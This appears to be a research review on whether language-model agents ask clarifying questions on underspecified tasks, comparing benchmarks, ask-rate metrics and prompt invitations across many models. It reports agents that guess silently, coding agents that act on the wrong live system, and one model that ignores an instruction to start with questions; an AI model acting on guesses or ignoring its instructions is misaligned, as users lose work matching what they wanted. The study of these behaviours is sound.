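# Do language-model agents ask clarifying questions when invited to? Default silence, recovered asking and what explains the gap

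## How asking is tested: unclear tasks, simulated users and invitations

Language-model agents are AI systems that carry out work such as fixing software over many steps, with little supervision. Users often leave out information the work depends on. An agent can then guess what the user meant, or ask a clarifying question about what the user wants or about facts the user holds. Most agents guess unless their instructions invite questions. Many ask far more often when invited, and researchers disagree about why.

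In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of vaguely worded coding requests, the request was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user meant sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order. CodeLlama-70B wrote code without asking, sorting the list by ID in ascending order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the IDs, and needed three turns to reach the sorting order.

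*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up the answer, separates agents that state an assumption and proceed from agents that show no sign of noticing that information is missing. A stated assumption is better for the user, who can correct it afterwards, but both count as not asking in an ask rate.

### Agents and scaffolds

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a terminal or a file editor. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs each command it writes and returns the output. The model then uses that output to write the next command, and this continues until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The surrounding program, called a scaffold or sometimes a harness, also supplies the prompts, the tools and the step limit.

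The scaffold alone can change how often an agent asks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four scaffolds on 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information. Averaged over the models, agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked in 26.6% of runs on the unclear versions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. An ask rate therefore describes the combination of a model and a scaffold.

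### Making a task unclear

Researchers usually start from a complete task with an automatic check, such as a bug report with hidden tests for the repaired code, and remove details. The complete version provides a baseline for comparison and the answers to the agent's questions. Requests that were vague from the start make poor test material because there is usually no reliable record of what the user wanted, so *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided them.

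Researchers remove the details in several ways. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model summarize whole bug reports. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) builds its opening requests from the titles of bug reports, then uses another prompt to remove anything that would let an agent avoid the conversation. In a manual review, 13% of these requests needed changes.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks unclear by removing or altering single pieces of information. A language model identifies each removable piece and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and guessability (whether the agent could recover the value anyway). The piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The method can then delete the piece or replace it with a vaguer phrase. In one spreadsheet task, the original asks for sky-blue header cells and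 gives the exact colour code. The variants ask for a changed background without naming a colour, for "a specific shade of blue", or for "an appropriate color".

The agent doesn't always need the detail that was removed. Another of their tasks asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a table of salary rates, and to create a payroll spreadsheet. The shortened version omits the calculation but still names both files and asks for a column headed "Total Earnings", so a sensible person might well carry on without asking.

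Pu and colleagues dealt with this by running agents on the shortened tasks. They made 233 candidates by deleting details from office tasks. Agents failed 146 of these on every attempt, had mixed results on 54 and reliably solved 15. The other 18 had become different but valid tasks. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 might become a request for all users. They discarded those 18 but deliberately kept some tasks that agents reliably solve without the missing detail. These make up 70 of the 285 tasks in the released benchmark. Not asking is often the right choice on them, so an ask rate of 100% on the benchmark would not be ideal.

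### The simulated user

Experiments with thousands of runs cannot easily use people to answer the agent's questions, so most use a simulated user, which is a second language model that has the full task description.

Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the complete request, the shortened one and a list of what is missing, and instruct it to supply the exact missing values when the agent asks for them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user plays the person who reported the bug and may use only what the full report and its attached notes contain. If the report does not cover a question, it replies that it does not have the information. When a shortened report mentioned only "a method" that failed on byte strings, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method, and the simulated user named it.

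*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) replaces free conversation with an ask tool. The tool compares each question with a list of known gaps, returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". This makes scoring repeatable, but the tool is much stricter than a colleague would be. The model that does the matching reached 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels, so it sometimes rejects a good question.

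A more general weakness of simulated users is that their manner affects the session. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares a neutral simulated user with the benchmark's own on the same agents. The average number of exchanges rose from 3.67 to 6.99 for GPT 5.5 and from 3.60 to 6.88 for Opus 4.8, but only from 2.39 to 2.97 for Kimi K2.6. This makes counts of questions or turns hard to compare across studies that use different simulated users. The ask rate is less affected, because a simulated user that only replies cannot influence whether the agent asks its first question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also be less cooperative than simulated ones.

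### Forms of invitation

An invitation is anything in the prompt or the tools that permits, urges or requires the agent to ask. A test without an invitation is in the default condition. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' default prompt contains the shortened bug report and a list of steps: explore the code, reproduce the error, edit the source, rerun the script, consider edge cases. The prompt doesn't forbid questions, but it doesn't include a step for asking them.

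The smallest addition is an ask tool, a function for putting a question to the user, listed without comment beside the terminal and the file editor. Even without comment, its presence implies that somebody will answer. Experimenters often add more than the tool. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that run into obstacles such as read-only files. They introduced a tool for handing the task to a human together with instructions on when to use it, so their results measure the combined effect.

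The next kind of invitation gives the agent permission to ask. In the mildest wording used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the agent may ask if anything is unclear and may go ahead if everything is clear. In their strongest wording, they urge it to ask, telling it that success depends on having all the relevant details and recommending questions even for minor ambiguities. Pu and colleagues also urge the agent to ask, by adding a note to its instructions that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, that the task may lack critical information, and that the agent should use the ask tool to obtain it. If the test is meant to measure whether an agent notices missing information, this warning gives away part of the answer.

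The strongest form of invitation is a compulsory question step. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agent that they were withholding details and required it to start by asking questions. Qwen 3 Coder skipped this step often enough that they gave it a phase in which it could output only questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) includes such a phase for every agent. The agent inspects the client's materials, asks questions and decides when to stop, and it may not write code until the phase ends.

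Results under one form of invitation do not carry over to another, because the forms test different things. Requiring the agent to ask pushes the ask rate towards 100% by design, so it can show how good the questions are and how well the agent uses the answers, but not whether the agent would have asked without the requirement. When asking is only permitted, the agent has to notice that information is missing and decide that the gap is worth an interruption. When the agent is urged to ask, it mainly has to notice the gap, because the prompt already encourages it to interrupt.

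Two studies of the same three models on related office tasks give a rough idea of how much urging models to ask changes their behavior. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which enabled an ask tool, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. With the note Pu and colleagues used to urge models to ask, the figures were 87%, 79% and 32%. The studies used different selections of tasks, and their prompts may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the note's effect. The comparison also suggests caution about ranking models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails GPT-5.2 by 29 percentage points in one study and by 8 in the other.

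Within a single study, small changes in wording also affect how many questions a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting by, waiting to answer. It asked 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

### Measures of asking

The basic measure is the ask rate:

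Ask rate = runs with at least one question ÷ all runs

Even this simple figure depends on how much of the session a study covers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues look only at the first three turns when they test whether agents detect a gap, while Gulati and colleagues count questions anywhere in the session.

A high ask rate is good only if the agent asks where it needs to. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a study of agents that turn written engineering briefs into inputs for design software, permission to ask corrected all six remaining misreadings but also produced 45 questions on briefs that were already complete. Limiting questions to items the agent had marked as assumptions removed the needless questions but also lost three correct outcomes.

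For this reason a good test includes complete tasks alongside incomplete ones and measures the ask rate on each kind:

- Missed-question rate = underspecified tasks on which the agent does not ask ÷ all underspecified tasks
- Unneeded-question rate = fully specified tasks on which the agent asks ÷ all fully specified tasks
- Separation = ask rate on underspecified tasks − ask rate on fully specified tasks

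With one run per task, separation also equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent whose asking is unrelated to need scores 0, however often it asks.

Suppose an agent faces 100 complete and 100 incomplete tasks, and an invitation raises its ask rate from 5% to 90% on both kinds.

| | Without invitation | With invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tasks on which it asks | 5 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
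| Complete tasks on which it asks | 5 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Missed-question rate | 95% | 10% |
| Unneeded-question rate | 5% | 90% |
| Separation | 0 | 0 |

The agent has become no better at telling the two kinds of task apart, though an experimenter who ran only the incomplete tasks would report a large recovery. Its accuracy, the share of all 200 tasks on which it correctly asks or correctly stays silent, is 50% in both columns, the same as for a coin toss. (With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy is (1 + separation) / 2.) If the invitation had left the asking rate on complete tasks at 5%, separation would have risen to 0.85.

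Separation is a poor measure of judgement when an agent almost never or almost always asks. An agent that asks on only 5% of incomplete tasks cannot score above 0.05, even if it recognises every gap. A separation near zero in the default condition is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks judgement. Separation is more informative under an invitation, where the agent asks often enough for a difference to appear.

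None of these measures takes account of what the agent asks. Trinh and colleagues introduced Ask-F1 to do so. Each of their tasks contains several blockers, gaps that the agent cannot get past without outside help, and the score combines two shares:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

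This formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve four blockers. Recall is 80% and precision is 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make asking so many irrelevant questions look acceptable. Because every task in the benchmark has blockers, Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether an agent refrains from asking when nothing is missing. Testing that requires complete tasks and a measure of separation.

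### The question in dispute

There are three possible explanations for why an agent that is silent by default starts to ask once invited. The first is that silence is a learned default, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument that training for completion makes agents persist. If so, the model can already recognise a gap, so an invitation should raise asking mainly on incomplete tasks and separation should grow. The second, which Trinh and colleagues defend, is that models lack the judgement of when to ask. In that case, an invitation should produce more questions but not target them where they are needed, and separation and Ask-F1 should stay low. The third is that the agent is silent because of the situation the prompt describes, often one with nobody there to answer. Asking should then rise or fall with what the invitation implies about the user and the task.

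## How often models ask when nobody invites them

Until late 2024, chat models almost never asked a clarifying question unless the prompt steered them towards one. Several models from mid-2025 ask readily when a request has an obvious gap. Models working as agents still mostly carry on without asking, and there is little evidence on whether that is changing.

### Chat models in 2022 and 2023

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, took 200 trivia questions and made an ambiguous version of each by removing a name or noun. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They gave both versions to text-davinci-002, a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3. When the prompt only introduced a conversation between a user and a question-answering bot, the model almost always picked one possible meaning of an ambiguous question and answered it instead of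 asking for clarification.

Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the bot asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous made little difference. The model asked about some of the ambiguous questions, and its accuracy over both versions rose from 34.25% to 37.5%. Forcing it to ask every time raised accuracy to 53.5%, so it had been getting some questions wrong because it didn't ask.

The model could nevertheless tell the two versions apart. Kuhn and colleagues showed it five questions labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by a new one. The probability it gave the label "True" reliably distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. The researchers inferred that models can detect ambiguity without acting on it, and guessed, without testing it, that the training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions. The labelled examples came from the same collection as the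 test questions, so the model may have learned what to look for partly from them.

ChatGPT gave similar results a few months later. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested it and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, on two sets of ambiguous questions, one about general texts and the other about finance. Human raters judged whether each reply contained a question that would help resolve the ambiguity. With an ordinary prompt, neither model asked any helpful questions on either set, even after seeing a worked example.

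Deng and colleagues then gave the models an explicit choice between asking and answering. ChatGPT's share of helpful questions rose to 17.6% on the general texts but stayed at zero on finance. When they also told it to analyse the ambiguity before choosing, the share reached 32.4% on the general texts and 26.7% on finance. ChatGPT was still poor at deciding when a question was necessary. On finance, its F1 score for that decision (the same kind of average as Ask-F1) was 28.0 out of 100, while a model with specialised training scored 86.9.

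### Chat models up to August 2025

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of uninvited asking across model generations in *HumanAgencyBench*. They tested 25 chat models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of people's control over their lives, including asking clarifying questions. To test this behaviour, they had GPT-4.1 write requests for advice that each lacked an essential fact, then used an automatic filter to select 500 varied examples. In one, a traveller with a downtown hotel and $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food but doesn't name the city. The models received only the request, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation).

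OpenAI's o3 graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost:

- 10 points for containing no clarifying question
- 4 points if its questions missed the most important gap
- 3 points if its questions were hard to understand
- 2 points if it did not explain why it needed the information

The score is therefore a lower limit on how often a model asks. A reply with a question keeps between 1 and 10 points, so a model that scores 62% must have asked in at least 62% of its replies. Low scores are harder to interpret, since a model could in principle get one by asking many bad questions. Sturgeon and colleagues say the models that scored under 10% virtually never asked. Three other models they tried as graders ranked the chat models in nearly the same order on this behaviour.

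The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. The four newest scored far higher: 62.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, 77.9% for GPT-5, 78.3% for Grok 4 and 81.4% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.4% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 77.9% for GPT-5 nine months later, in August 2025. Google's models scored between 5.7% and 10.8%, and Meta's between 2.5% and 5.7%. The latest Google and Meta models in the comparison date from April 2025, so it cannot show whether those companies' later models also scored higher.

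General ability doesn't explain these scores well. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other in April 2025, but GPT-4.1 scored 35.3% and o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 4.3%. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, also found that reasoning improved models' code but didn't lead them to ask more questions. Nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions than the task required.

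The swings in Anthropic's scores also look more like the result of training choices than of a steadily growing skill. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1%, the October version scored 66.9%, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell back to 31.4%.

The October version's habit of asking was also fragile. Its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues later ran nine models from 2026 on 100 of the requests to see whether this was typical. One system prompt told the models to support the user's autonomy, and another told them to be direct and avoid follow-up questions. All nine scored higher with the first prompt, by 5 to 22 percentage points, which is fairly modest given that the second discourages questions outright. Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that the fragility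 may not be general, but they did not retest Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A larger gap in the evidence is that all 500 requests lack an essential fact. The scores show that newer chat models ask more, but not how often models ask unneeded questions or whether they ask more often when a fact is missing than when the request is complete.

### Computer-use agents in 2026

Coding agents mostly asked no questions in the default condition of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, and browser agents behave similarly when they look things up. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks. In 38 tasks the agent gathers information from live websites, and in the other 36 it takes an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on a copy of a real site.

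For each task, four simulated users rewrite the request in their own words and answer the agent's questions. Each user has a detailed profile, such as a retired person with a modest income or a manager working to a deadline. The agent also receives each task once in its original wording. A case is one model doing one task for one user, so each model has 152 information cases and 144 action cases with rewritten requests.

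The agents always had an ask tool, which they could use up to five times per task. Providing the tool is itself a mild invitation to ask, so the agents would probably have asked less often in a strict default condition without it.

GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of its information cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in 0% to 4.6%. The models had reason to ask, because users in GPT-6 Astra's information cases mentioned only about 76% of the task's requirements, even counting what they added when it asked.

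These ask rates cover all the rewritten requests, including some with nothing missing, so they do not directly measure how often agents failed to ask a necessary question. Comparing them with rates on the original requests gives a rough check on whether the agents ask when they need to. GPT-6 Astra asked questions on 21.1% of the original information requests, which state every requirement, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 7.9%. Both rates are within 4 percentage points of those for the rewritten requests. With only 38 original requests, one case changes the rate by 2.6 points, so neither difference is good evidence that the agent was responding to missing information.

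Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, only 24% targeted a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them targeted an omission, compared with 42% of the 65 questions from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Agents asked much more on the action tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3% and MiniMax M3 in 40.3%, though Grok 4.6 asked in only 2.8%. Much of the difference depends on what the user said about the final step. When the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

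A user who wants to see an email before it goes out is in effect asking for a question, so the 78% mainly reflects agents following this kind of instruction. The 16% is closer to a measure of how often they ask uninvited. Some of the questions about things the user had already said were probably also requests for confirmation.

The possible damage from a mistake seems to influence agents less than an explicit request for review does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on unclear instructions for maintaining live software systems. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because it was unclear which one the user meant. Their behavior depended only weakly on cues about how much an action could affect.

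### Whether the questions helped

Li and colleagues also checked whether agents that asked about a missing requirement went on to meet it. On information tasks, they did in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request stated the same requirements. On action tasks, they did in 14 of 20 cases (70%).

Agents ask more on harder tasks, so comparing cases with and without a question doesn't show whether asking is useful. On the same task, cases with a question had better results for four of the models and worse results for the other five. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per case and took 9.5 more steps. On rewritten requests, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change well within the margin of error. On action tasks with their original,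 complete wording, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%.

The simulated user's answers caused some of the failures. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. All four attempts failed, while the agent that received the original request did not ask and succeeded. A real user could also give a wrong date, but would not have a hidden task description for the answer to contradict. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether asking real people helps.

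Good questions could also have prevented only some of the failures. Li and colleagues examined cases where a rewritten request led to a worse result than the original. In 17.1% of them, the agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong.

### Why a rising chat score does not show that agents ask more

For each of four developers, the table lists the latest chat model that Sturgeon and colleagues tested and the newer model that Li and colleagues ran as an agent. For OpenAI, it uses the standard version of GPT-5.

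| Developer | Chat model and clarifying-question score | Agent model | Ask rate, information tasks | Ask rate, action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 77.9% | GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 62.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 78.3% | Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 8.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

No model has scores on both tests, so the table does not measure how much less a given model asks when it works as an agent. It does show that a high chat score is a poor predictor of how often a developer's later agents ask. Grok 4 had one of the highest chat scores, but Grok 4.6 hardly asked when working as an agent.

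One likely reason is that the gaps in the chat test are much easier to see. Sturgeon and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to make it "extremely obvious" what was missing, as when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation without naming the city. A request to an agent can lack a requirement and still look complete. In one example from Li and colleagues, a simulated user asked for a nearby gym instead of naming the three businesses in the original task. The agent found a gym and satisfied the user, but met none of the original requirements.

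Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that the visibility of the gap matters. They removed either the goal of a task, the context needed to carry it out, or the constraints on what the agent may do, and found that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. Their results allow a rough estimate of the size of the difference. They calculated how much the success rate would rise if every run with a question had gone as well as runs with full instructions:

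Estimated gain ≈ ask rate × (success rate with full instructions − success rate of the runs that asked)

The success rate with full instructions was 76.5%. With constraints missing, no run succeeded and the estimated gain was 3.2 percentage points, which implies an ask rate of about 4% (3.2 ÷ 76.5). With the goal missing, the gain was 24.1 points, which implies an ask rate of about 32% if hardly any of the runs that asked succeeded. Both estimates assume that agents asked on tasks of ordinary difficulty. A missing goal is easier to detect than a missing constraint because it leaves the required output unspecified, while instructions that omit a constraint can still look complete.

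Asking is also easier in a chat. A chat model can give general advice and add a question in the same message, and Sturgeon and colleagues' grading doesn't deduct points for this. The model's turn then ends whether or not it has asked. A browser agent has to stop working and call a tool to ask, and it usually has something else to try, such as another search or a plausible default. The chat model in the restaurant example can learn the city only from the user.

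The surrounding instructions may also affect how often models ask. Sturgeon and colleagues ran their main test without a system prompt, while an agent always works under its scaffold's instructions. A word limit reduced asking in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a scaffold's instructions could plausibly do the same in other models, although the later test on 2026 models suggests that most are less sensitive.

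Li and colleagues' results cannot establish a trend over time in how often agents ask without an invitation. Two of the three newest models of the nine asked the most on information tasks, but the third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asked in only 2.0% of cases. Each of the nine also comes from a different developer, so the results cannot separate the effect of a later release date from differences in how the companies train their models. Measuring a trend would require running successive models from one developer on the same tasks, in the same scaffold and without an invitation.

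## Ambig-SWE: the same coding tasks with and without an invitation to ask

*Ambig-SWE* is the most direct test of how an invitation to ask affects agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave six models the same coding tasks in complete and shortened form, and varied the prompt's instructions about asking questions. They first posted the study in February 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its three experiments measure how much answers help an agent that is required to ask, how often agents ask when asking is optional, and how good their questions are.

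The models are old by now, with Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Deepseek-v2 dating from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder from 2025. The results are therefore better evidence of how differently models can react to the same invitation than of what a current agent will do. Newer models given an ask tool also vary widely in how often they use it.

### Complete and shortened bug reports

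The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Each report has tests that check the finished code. The set's creators had dropped reports that human annotators found too vague, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the original reports as complete.

GPT-4o then summarized each report, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out enough that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words and 8.5% of the specific entities, such as names. Half kept at most 3% of the entities.

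The agents worked in three settings:

- **Full:** The agent gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it. It cannot contact the user.
- **Hidden:** The agent gets only the summary. It cannot contact the user, and the prompt doesn't mention asking.
- **Interaction:** The agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user, who has the full report, the developers' discussion and the paths of the files that need changing.

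GPT-4o also plays the user. It answers briefly and takes part in at most three exchanges, though an agent can ask several questions in one message. The Full setting doesn't supply the file paths, so an agent that asks can learn what an agent with the complete report has to find by searching the code.

All six models ran in the OpenHands scaffold. The four older models had up to 30 steps per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had up to 100, along with updated prompts and a newer version of the scaffold. Comparisons between the two groups therefore reflect the set-up as well as the models.

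### What the answers are worth

In the first experiment, agents in the Interaction setting had to ask questions, and Qwen 3 Coder asked its questions in a separate questions-only phase. The prompt listed asking questions ahead of exploring the code.

Every model solved more of the shortened tasks with answers than without, but fewer than with the full report. Qwen 3 Coder had the highest resolve rate in the Interaction setting, at 46%. The table gives approximate figures for the other five models.

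| Model | Hidden | Interaction | Full | Interaction as a share of Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | at least 24% | 42% | 69% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | at least 23% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | at least 15% | 27% | 34% | 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 5–7% | 7% | 12% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3–4% | 5% | 9% | 54% |

Some of these figures are calculated from others in the study. The Full rate is the Interaction rate divided by the share in the last column. The Hidden figures are mostly based on the largest relative gain from Hidden to Interaction that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report, 74%, so no model's Hidden rate can be lower than its Interaction rate divided by 1.74. The Interaction rates for Deepseek-v2 and Llama average the runs that obtained file locations with those that did not. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives 44.5%, but the study's text reports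 41.8%, so that model's figures could be a few points off.

The share of the Full rate makes the answers look more useful than they were, because an agent solves some shortened tasks without any answers. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between Hidden and Full the answers closed:

Share of gap closed = (Interaction − Hidden) ÷ (Full − Hidden)

For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the answers closed at most (39.6 − 22.8) ÷ (49.5 − 22.8), or 63%, of the gap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues at one point describe the 80% as a share of the gap, which is too high. For Claude Sonnet 4, the answers closed at most about 40% of the gap.

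Claude Sonnet 4 thus did only slightly better with answers than its predecessor, although it is a much stronger programmer when it has the full report. Its skill did help somewhat on shortened tasks without answers, where it searched the code at length and tried several solutions. The searching made those runs so expensive that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran only 100 of the 500 tasks in the Hidden setting. Its gain from answers is still statistically significant, but the evidence (p = 0.03) is weaker than for any other model.

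Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that current training may not prepare capable models well to use what a user tells them. Alternatively, three exchanges with a terse user may convey too little for any programmer, however good, to pass the hidden tests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A later result suggests that agents can solve more tasks when they get answers or handle missing information better. *Ask or Assume* describes a scaffold in which one part detects missing information and another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of tasks on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a standard single agent. The model and the scaffold both differ from those in *Ambig-SWE*, so either or both could explain the higher figure.

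Like Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 Coder solved some shortened tasks without help, often by filling in missing details from memory. In a task about two-digit years in dates, it recalled internet standards and common conventions, assumed that the existing cutoff of 70 was the problem, and wrote a correct fix. This could be general knowledge, but the projects are public, so the model may also have seen the real fix during training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention such leakage as a possible reason for some of the higher Hidden rates. If it occurred, the experiment understates how much answers would help on code that a model has never seen.

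These gains do not show the effect of telling an agent that it may ask, because the agents were required to ask. An agent that is only permitted to ask gains nothing on tasks where it stays silent. It also isn't warned that the report is incomplete, as the agents required to ask were.

### Answers about file locations

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared runs in which the agent learned which files to change with runs in which it did not. An agent can find these files by searching, so an answer that names them saves effort but doesn't reveal anything about what the user wants.

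The older open models depended most on this help. Deepseek-v2 solved 13.2% of tasks with the file locations and 4.6% without them, which is below its result in the Hidden setting. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 36.9% and 24.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, which is better at navigating a codebase, solved 46.6% with the locations and 43.8% without.

Qwen 3 Coder scored 40.2% with file locations from the user and 47.6% without them. In its logs, the model receives a file location, then searches the code for the same information as if it had not asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues interpret this as a fixed routine for SWE-bench-style tasks. The routine could also explain why the model ignores an instruction to start with questions.

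Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of tasks when it obtained file locations, which happened on 9% of tasks, and 37.9% when it did not. The agent asked questions in both groups, so a blog post, *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), is wrong to present these figures as the results with and without clarifying questions. The agents chose when to ask about files, so the two groups may contain tasks of different difficulty. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that file locations raised the resolve rate, for this model or any of the others.

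### Three wordings of the same invitation

The second experiment made asking optional. Each task appeared at random in either its complete or its shortened form, and the prompt contained one of three invitations:

- **Neutral:** The agent should ask if anything is unclear, and otherwise go ahead.
- **Moderate:** The agent should check carefully for missing details before starting, should not hesitate to ask, and should skip questions only if it is absolutely sure that nothing is missing.
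- **Strong:** The agent should treat questions as essential to success, even for minor ambiguities.

Without an invitation, the models almost never asked questions. The next table shows the two error rates under each wording. It also shows the ask rate on shortened tasks and the separation, which are calculated from those error rates. The unneeded-question rate is the same as the ask rate on complete tasks.

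| Model | Wording | Missed-question rate | Unneeded-question rate | Ask rate on shortened tasks | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% | 56% | 0.48 |
| | Moderate | 42% | 10% | 58% | 0.48 |
| | Strong | 18% | 3% | 82% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.19 |
| | Moderate | 9% | 24% | 91% | 0.67 |
| | Strong | 10% | 36% | 90% | 0.54 |
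| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Neutral | 97% | 0% | 3% | 0.03 |
| | Moderate | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.08 |
| | Strong | 66% | 6% | 34% | 0.28 |
| Deepseek-v2 | Neutral | 31% | 30% | 69% | 0.39 |
| | Moderate | 83% | 8% | 17% | 0.09 |
| | Strong | 94% | 4% | 6% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% | 43% | −0.03 |
| | Moderate | 9% | 95% | 91% | −0.04 |
| | Strong | 6% | 93% | 94% | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | All three | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

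Under the strong wording, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on similar shares of the shortened tasks, 90% and 94%, but the invitation led Llama to ask almost as often when the report was complete. Llama's separation was close enough to zero under all three wordings that chance could explain it.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded much more usefully. Under the neutral wording, its separation was only 0.19, but that was the highest possible score at such a low ask rate, because it asked questions only on shortened tasks. The moderate wording raised its ask rate by 72 percentage points on shortened tasks and 24 points on complete ones, where questions were not needed. Stronger wording did not raise the rate further on shortened tasks, but it added another 12 points on complete ones.

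The moderate wording made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, but the strong wording raised its ask rate on shortened tasks from 58% to 82% and lowered its rate on complete tasks from 10% to 3%. This is the best result in the experiment, and it came from a prompt that tells the agent to ask about even minor ambiguities. If the model had simply been following that instruction, it should have asked more unneeded questions too.

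Claude Haiku 3.5 moved in the same direction, but even under the strong wording it asked no questions on two thirds of the shortened tasks.

Deepseek-v2, by contrast, did best under the neutral wording, where it asked on 69% of shortened tasks. When the prompt urged it most strongly to ask, it asked on only 6%. The share of complete tasks on which it asked also fell, from 30% to 4%, so it asked less overall instead of becoming more selective. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it.

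Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any wording, although it can write questions and use the replies. In the questions-only phase of the first experiment, it asked more questions than any other model and went on to solve the most tasks. However, the model was told in that experiment that details were missing, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise an incomplete report without being told.

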